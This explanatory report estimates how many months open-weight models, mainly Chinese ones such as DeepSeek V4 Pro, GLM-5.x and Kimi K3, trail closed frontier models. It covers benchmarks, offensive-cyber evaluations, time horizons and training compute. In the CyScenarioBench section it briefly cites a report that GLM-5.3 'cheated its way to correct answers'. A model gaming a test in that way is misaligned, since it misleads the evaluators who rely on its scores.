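Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI does not publish its tasks. That is the price of keeping them out of training data. The other gaps are easier to fix. CAISI's table for V4 Pro has no column for GPT-5, although the 8-month figure depends on a match with that model. Four benchmarks appear in both this table and the earlier one for Kimi K2 Thinking, and V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all of them:

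| Benchmark | GPT-5 (December 2025 table) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026 table) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA (Diamond in May) | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, so the scores are not strictly comparable. If they are close to comparable, GPT-5 must have done better elsewhere for the two models to come out level, most likely in hacking, where it led in December. V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran it on only some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

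The measured lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI devotes a whole domain of its suite to one set of puzzles, which it scores differently from the official method. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results, a constraint DeepSeek did not face when it chose what to put in its own report. Committing in advance does not rule out bias, because CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluations that Chinese models were weakest at hacking and software tasks. But testing those abilities requires including such tasks, and leaving them out would have made the lag look too short.

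A wrongly configured model would also score too low. To rule this out, CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence about the long agent tasks, where V4 Pro did worst. A fault in how the model calls tools or handles a long record might not show up on a multiple-choice exam.

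CAISI also has an interest in the results, because its parent department is responsible for American competitiveness. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The department can also influence what the public sees. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about the same reports.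 CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so any pause was short or incomplete.

This political control could bias which evaluations appear and when, but I see less sign that it biased the numbers. Not all American officials want the lag to look long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, describes Chinese open-weight models as competitive with leading American systems and uses this to argue for stronger action. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. For example, it reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on 5 of 7 benchmarks.

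I would trust CAISI's 8-month figure as a measure of the lag on a test suite with a lot of hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and long programming tasks. DeepSeek's 2-month figure fairly describes the lag on exam-style tests, but a lag is hardest to see on those tests.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and that its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the lag was about six months. yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 3.4 months because GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index.

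Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Even Opus 4.6, released in February, had scored 60% in the May evaluation. Once again, the developer's figures differed most from CAISI's on a benchmark that developers cannot see.

CAISI was fairly generous to Z.ai in other respects. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics contests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, whereas it had reproduced one of DeepSeek's.

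CAISI estimated a lag of 8 months in May and 6 months in July, but it changed the tests in between, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The July suite dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, the widest gap on any of the nine tests. This removed abstract reasoning from the suite, so the other four domains counted for more. CAISI also added ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

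The scores of the two Chinese models suggest that the new test suite mattered. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within about 2 points of each other on seven of their eight shared benchmarks, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower. On the eighth, the hacking set, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. It would be surprising if results this similar reflected four months of American progress, the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Part of the improvement may be real, since CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability closer to the frontier than its overall ability, but part probably comes from the new suite. CAISI's promise not to choose tests by their results applies within one evaluation, so it doesn't make two evaluations with different tests comparable.

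### When a national gap is also an open-closed gap

CAISI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. It defines a frontier model as one more capable than any earlier model from the same country, whether or not its weights are public. The American models in this comparison include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

The national gap equals the open-closed lag only if the best closed model is American, the best open-weight model is Chinese, and no closed Chinese model is better than that open-weight one. These conditions seem to have held in the spring and summer of 2026, so the 8- and 6-month estimates can be compared with the others in this report. But each condition has failed or could fail as the market changes.

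In July 2024 the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the very short open-closed lag at that time gave little indication of how far Chinese models were behind. In CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss beat both Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, so the best open-weight score on that benchmark was American, and the gap between open and closed models was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

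The gap between American and Chinese models can also be shorter than the gap between closed and open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, rated Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 at hacking, although Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights. Until it did, the strongest Chinese model on that measure was not open-weight. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed permanently. CAISI's four general evaluations cover only open-weight Chinese models, so if a closed Chinese model is stronger, the true national gap is shorter than CAISI's figure.

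The gap between open and closed models and the gap between Chinese and American models have tended to coincide because American companies have kept their best models closed. The House Homeland Security Committee says the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. In Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best American open-weight model also trails the best Chinese one. If an American company published the weights of a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, the open-closed lag would drop to zero and the national gap would stay the same. The open-closed lag could also grow without a change in the national gap. The committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, which could leave the best Chinese model level with CAISI's trend line but unavailable to download.

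## Cybersecurity and long autonomous tasks

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 on exam questions but fell well behind on tasks with many steps, such as hacking and rewriting software. Evaluators test hacking with both short exercises and simulated attacks that would take a human expert many hours. Open-weight models usually trail closed models by a longer time on the simulated attacks than on the short exercises.

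### Short tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of how well open-weight and closed models hack. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 tasks, each covering a specific skill. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

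At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 20 times the token budget, the open-weight models matched the same closed models.

The long test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers, where a model has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on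 this test, outside the range of 4 to 7 months in AISI's summary.

For the first 11 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6, which it had matched on the short tasks, but then it stalled. AISI points out that the model could have stalled because the next step needed more hacking skill than it had, or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that completes each step 93% of the time will finish a 32-step task in about 10% of runs, while a model that completes each step 99% of the time will finish in about 72%. The two would be only 6 points apart on a test of single steps. This is a simplification, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can recover from mistakes, but it is one reason a long test can separate models that look alike on short ones.

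AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to adjust prompts and tools to get the best performance out of the models, so it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight ones.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag of 4 to 5 months on narrow tasks is clearly shorter, but on The Last Ones both 2026 models lagged by about 7 months or more, which is within the earlier range. The evidence that the lag has shrunk therefore comes mainly from the narrow tasks.

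CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind in hacking, compared with six months behind overall. Hacking was therefore not GLM-5.2's weakest area, but its lag was longer on long hacking tasks.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due for release. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

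The lag in months depends on what counts as catching up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the first completion by any model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to April 2026. K3 was three to four months behind if one completion is enough, but it had not caught up at all if it has to be as reliable as the best closed models. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

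The evaluators also ran ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in a browser component and gives credit for each stage the model reaches towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of ability.

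### One model, four different lags

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. On 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

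GLM-5.3's lag behind the closed frontier varies widely across four other tests. Each lag in this table ends on 28 August, the date implied by Z.ai's two-week delay.

| Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | Ahead of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None against that model |
| Anthropic's tests of building attacks | Close to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months, if close counts as a match |
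| Cyber ECI (a combined index) | Between GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | Similar results first seen in GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Up to 8.5 months |

The CyberGym score of 84.5% comes from Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, so it should do best on tests of that skill. The comparison with Fable 5 may also favour GLM-5.3, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, and some published scores, including those in Mozilla's report, are for this version.

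Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could carry out the whole process of building an attack without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to it. Anthropic is comparing a competitor's model with its own, although it has no obvious interest in making the competitor look strong.

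The longest lag, at most 8.5 months, comes from the security company Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The lag is counted from GPT-5.2, the first closed model in which Irregular saw the same kind of progress. It is an upper limit because later closed models continued that progress, and GLM-5.3 may match one of those instead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) confirms only that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

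Remembering code from training may have helped GLM-5.3 on tests of finding flaws. In a separate evaluation, Irregular planted flaws in public code and found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had also seen this in closed models, so it is unclear whether memory shortens the measured lag or raises the scores of open and closed models equally.

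GLM-5.3 looks strongest on short tasks and weakest on long attacks. This pattern fits AISI's finding, though it comes from four testers using four different methods, not from a controlled experiment.

### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of its capability index, gives the best-known estimate of the lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. The 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), lists scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share the lead at 171.

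This lag is counted to October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due. Counted to late August, as in the table above, it is 4 to 6 months. That is close to the 4 to 7 months that AISI found for earlier models, where AISI also counted to the open-weight model's release day. The 6 to 7 month lag on the Cyber ECI is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average on the general index, but this does not show that open-weight models are especially weak at hacking, because the longer figure includes the weeks after the weights were due and the four-month figure is an average under a lenient matching rule.

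Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it does not count towards a frontier of publicly released models. That makes GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, the first public model to score above 160, so the strict lag on 16 October was a little under six months.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 is 2 points behind GPT-5.5 and 3 ahead of GPT-5.4, and differences that small could easily change with new results.

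### Time horizons

METR tests models on long tasks other than hacking, mostly in software. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

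Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour and 20% of those that take ten hours. If each doubling of the task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, the model's success rate falls to 50% at about four hours, which is its time horizon. The rate falls to 80% at about 1 hour 40 minutes, a stricter horizon that METR also reports. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model works.

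Time horizons are convenient for measuring the lag because they have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon of closed models doubles at a steady rate, a ratio between two horizons converts directly into months:

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)

If the length of tasks that closed frontier models can complete doubles every six months, an open-weight model that can complete tasks half as long is six months behind.

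METR has published few measurements of open-weight models. In a preliminary evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

Lyptus Research applied the same idea to hacking, with 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail by about 5.7 months. This implies that open models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models can.

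The token budget affects time horizons more than the lag does. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the measured rate. If open-weight models gain more or less than closed ones from a larger budget, their measured lag will depend on the budget.

### Mozilla's fit to METR's data

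Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months. It found that closed models' time horizons were 1.74 times as long as open models' and doubled every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, or 4.4 months. Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so at the same ratio an open-weight model's would be about 7 hours.

The calculation, which Mozilla calls a "simplified reproduction", probably rests on very few open-weight models. Mozilla names version 1.1 of METR's data as its source. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the forum post *louismegatron's Shortform* noted that version 1.1 contained no Chinese models, although version 1.0 did. METR may have added some before Mozilla's September report.

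In Mozilla's fit, the time horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, and the lag would shrink until then instead of staying at 4.4 months. A few models that happened to be strong for their release dates could produce such a trend, so it is weak evidence for a forecast.

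Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so Mozilla draws too sharp a line when it concludes that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. On a curve as steep as the one in the invented example, a closed model with a 12-hour time horizon would complete about 65% of 8-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. An open-weight model with a 7-hour horizon would complete about 30% of 12-hour tasks. It would do worse than the closed model throughout the range, but would often still be useful.

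louismegatron argues that running a cheaper open-weight model more than once is enough to match the best closed models. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two attempts raise a 50% success rate to 75% and a 30% rate to 51%. Open-weight models are often cheap enough for this. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

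The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. Retrying helps an unreliable model more than one that lacks a necessary skill, which will fail every time. V4 Pro's low price, for example, did not help it past the steps where it got stuck. The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and can retry with the closed model too.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. According to METR, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update on public models, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The lag should remain measurable for longer than the score gap, because measuring it requires only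 the date when closed models passed the open-weight model's level. But once open-weight models also reach 16 hours, METR will need longer tasks to measure either.

### Furniture and office work

The lag is also long on some tasks unrelated to hacking. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on its test of photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with an average of four months on its general index. The best score on the furniture test rose by 52 points in ten months, or about 5 points a month, so seven months of progress is about 36 points. The test has only 60 photographs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of over 6 points, which is more than a month of progress. The seven-month figure is therefore approximate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a lag of that size.

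Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on the clearly defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even on those. The test did not measure the lag in months and included only 11 tasks, but its results fit the pattern of the long hacking tests.

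### Preparation time for defenders

Evaluators of hacking ability pay attention to the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit those flaws. AISI concludes that this time is short and supports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

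GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on the Cyber ECI in October, but defenders had only until late August, when its weights were due, to prepare for it. An open-weight developer can give defenders more time, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

The argument assumes that defenders have access to the best closed models, that the safeguards on those models hold, and that organisations install fixes before the time runs out. It also depends on which level of ability counts as dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's single completed run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, given initial access. For that level of ability, the preparation time was over by the end of July if Moonshot published the weights on schedule, even though K3 was still far less reliable than the best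 closed models. However, The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack on a real network would be harder.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious flaws that became public in October 2026. He thinks more people are now working to fix such flaws, and sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. He expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, the repair work was far from finished two months after GLM-5.3's weights were due, and a lag of four or five months is too short to fix everything.

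A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should plan for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security. This argument holds for any length of lag, provided open-weight models eventually reach that capability. A shorter lag makes the work more urgent but doesn't change what defenders need to do.

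### Matching a sudden jump

AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, but the open-weight models in its tests had only matched closed models from before the April jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The time to prepare before open-weight models match those jumps may therefore be shorter or longer.

Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that trend, closed models would have reached the same level of exploitation ability in November 2026. Open-weight models following the trend four months behind would have reached it in about March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview.

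An open-weight developer largely reproduced Mythos Preview's jump in cybersecurity ability much sooner than the earlier trend suggested. In July, K3 still could not complete a single full attack on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. GLM-5.3 is still 5 points lower on the Cyber ECI and did worse on Irregular's long attacks.

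That is one case, and the next jump may be harder to copy. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise on hacking tasks, which other developers can also do. If a jump comes mainly from a much larger model, an open-weight developer needs enough computing power to train one too.

On 1 December, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Such all-or-nothing results show when closed models succeeded but give little information about the models that fail. An open-weight model that scored zero could be a few months or several years from succeeding.

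## Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. An open-weight developer who wants to match a much larger closed model needs enough chips to train a model of that size. In 2024, open-weight models lagged closed models by about as much time in training compute as in scores. Since then, they have stayed a few months behind in scores while using roughly a tenth of the compute of closed models, as far as anyone can estimate.

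### How to estimate it

Closed developers rarely publish their training compute, but open-weight developers often publish enough to calculate it. Each token of training text costs about six operations per parameter. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives a simple formula, which Epoch AI has used for DeepSeek-V2:

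training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters, which matters because many large models are now mixtures of experts. These models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) for K2. The total would be about 32 times as high if all the parameters were active.

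The estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, and the additional 1.2 × 10²⁴ probably comes mostly from later training.

If a developer describes its chips but not its data, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this method for RoseTTAFold, an academic model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers ran 64 chips for four weeks, which comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips reached 30% of their top speed. At 60%, the estimate would double.

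Some developers publish neither, so estimates for their models are closer to guesses. Epoch AI labels its figures "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Its figure for GPT-5, 66 × 10²⁴, is speculative, and its figure for Z.ai's GLM-4 is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

### The lag in compute

The compute lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that took at least as much compute to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the lag was 16 months.

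Cottier's team at Epoch AI included compute in its 2024 report because it had historically been a good proxy for capability, Time reported. For these two models, the lag in compute matched the lag in capability, which the report also put at 16 months. The compute figure is a little more reliable than the capability figure because it doesn't depend on Meta alone. Mistral announced Mistral Large 2, whose training compute Epoch AI puts at about 21 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one day after Llama 3.1 405B.

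Open-weight training runs then stopped growing, and Llama 3.1 405B still has the highest compute of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. Training compute for closed models jumped in February 2025, when xAI introduced Grok 3 (350 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 (380 × 10²⁴ FLOP). As of late May 2026, every open-weight model in the table had used less than a ninth of the compute of either. The compute lag at that level was at least 15 months and still growing, while the average lag in scores was four months.

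Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that open-model developers had not fallen very far behind the frontier in training compute, though the gap had grown. It did not convert the gap into months, which is getting harder to do because the May table has no compute figures for leading closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Similar scores from much less compute

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI (May 2026 table) |
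|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 38 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 380 | 138 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | Open | 3.3 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and scores 7 points higher. Its March 2025 update scores within a point of GPT-4.5, which was trained with more than a hundred times as much compute. Kimi K2.5 scores about two points below GPT-5 and was trained with about an eleventh of the compute.

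DeepSeek-V3 used a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and is a better model. Much of this gain is ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and at that rate matching GPT-4 should have taken about 25 times less compute by then.

Kimi K2.5's lower training compute is harder to explain. The model came out less than six months after GPT-5, enough time for the compute needed to reach a given score to fall by a factor of about 2.3. That leaves a difference of about a factor of five. Some of it may be error in the GPT-5 estimate, and some of it reflects GPT-5's slightly higher score.

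Some very large closed training runs have also produced weaker models than their size would suggest. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with about a sixth of the compute. Open-weight developers look more efficient partly because they are compared with models that used a lot of compute but didn't turn out much better.

### Where the savings come from

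Some savings come from better algorithms. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text, and Moonshot trained K2 with one called Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) cites the company's earlier experiments, in which Muon substantially outperformed the more common AdamW with the same compute, model size and amount of data.

Better data also helps. The South Korean company SKT trained A.X K2, which has 33 billion active parameters, on about 8.2 trillion tokens of text. By the formula, that took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of Kimi K2's total. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model beat its predecessor by over 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, even though the predecessor was trained on more text, about 10 trillion tokens. SKT mainly credits cleaner data. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other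 changes between the two models.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the mixture-of-experts design. It describes six models, unrelated to Moonshot's K2, including two that the developers trained on the same data. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. The other has 36 billion parameters but uses about a seventh as many per token as the first, so it needed about a seventh of the compute. On every benchmark, the second model matched the first or came within a few points of it.

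Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, gave the biggest gain for the least compute. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI estimates that this raised total training compute from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6% increase came with a gain of almost 7 ECI points. By May 2025 the total had reached 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1 scored 9 points more than the original V3, a difference about as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

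Training after pretraining still improves models. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, the model Moonshot built it from, which has the same number of parameters. Larger models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between total parameters and score across the nine open-weight models tested, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models about twice its size.

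Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can close the gap, mainly because closed developers can use nearly all of these methods too. If both sides make the same saving, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, most favours developers who are behind, and Epoch AI guesses that it might reduce the compute needed several-fold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, but says the evidence is limited.

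Tests also hide part of the difference. Suppose one developer uses ever more compute on its models while another uses a fixed amount. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the first developer's effective compute grows faster. Earlier work from the same team as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) found that the two developers' models still converge in the long run on some common measures, including benchmarks with S-shaped score curves.

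The logistic curve from item response theory shows how a gap in test scores can shrink while the gap in ability grows. A low-compute model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and a high-compute model two units above it scores 88%, a gap of 38 points. If the low-compute model later rises to four units above the difficulty and the high-compute model to seven, they score 98% and 99.9%. The ability gap is now three units, but the score gap is under 2 points. This effect explains less of the small gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no maximum and keeps adding harder tests.

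### Compute that the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run of each model. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments, such as small runs that test whether a new method works before a large run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

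The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI compared the companies' reported compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. The exact shares are uncertain because the two companies' accounts cover different periods and converting FLOP to dollars requires several assumptions.

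Comparing only final training runs misses most of what open-weight and closed developers spend, and probably makes the poorer developers look better off than they are. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Estimates of training compute based on parameters times pretraining tokens leave out reinforcement learning, which is becoming harder to ignore. Reinforcement learning added a few percent to R1's training compute. For Kimi K3, Moonshot ran it in 51 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model could practise tasks, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. These estimates also leave out the compute a reasoning model uses to answer each question, which can raise its score without any extra training.

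### Kimi K3 and the supply of chips

Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes it as almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, most open-weight developers before K3 had put their extra compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and their models had stayed at around a trillion parameters.

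Total size doesn't determine training compute. The model summary on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. The formula can still give a range if we assume low and high token counts.

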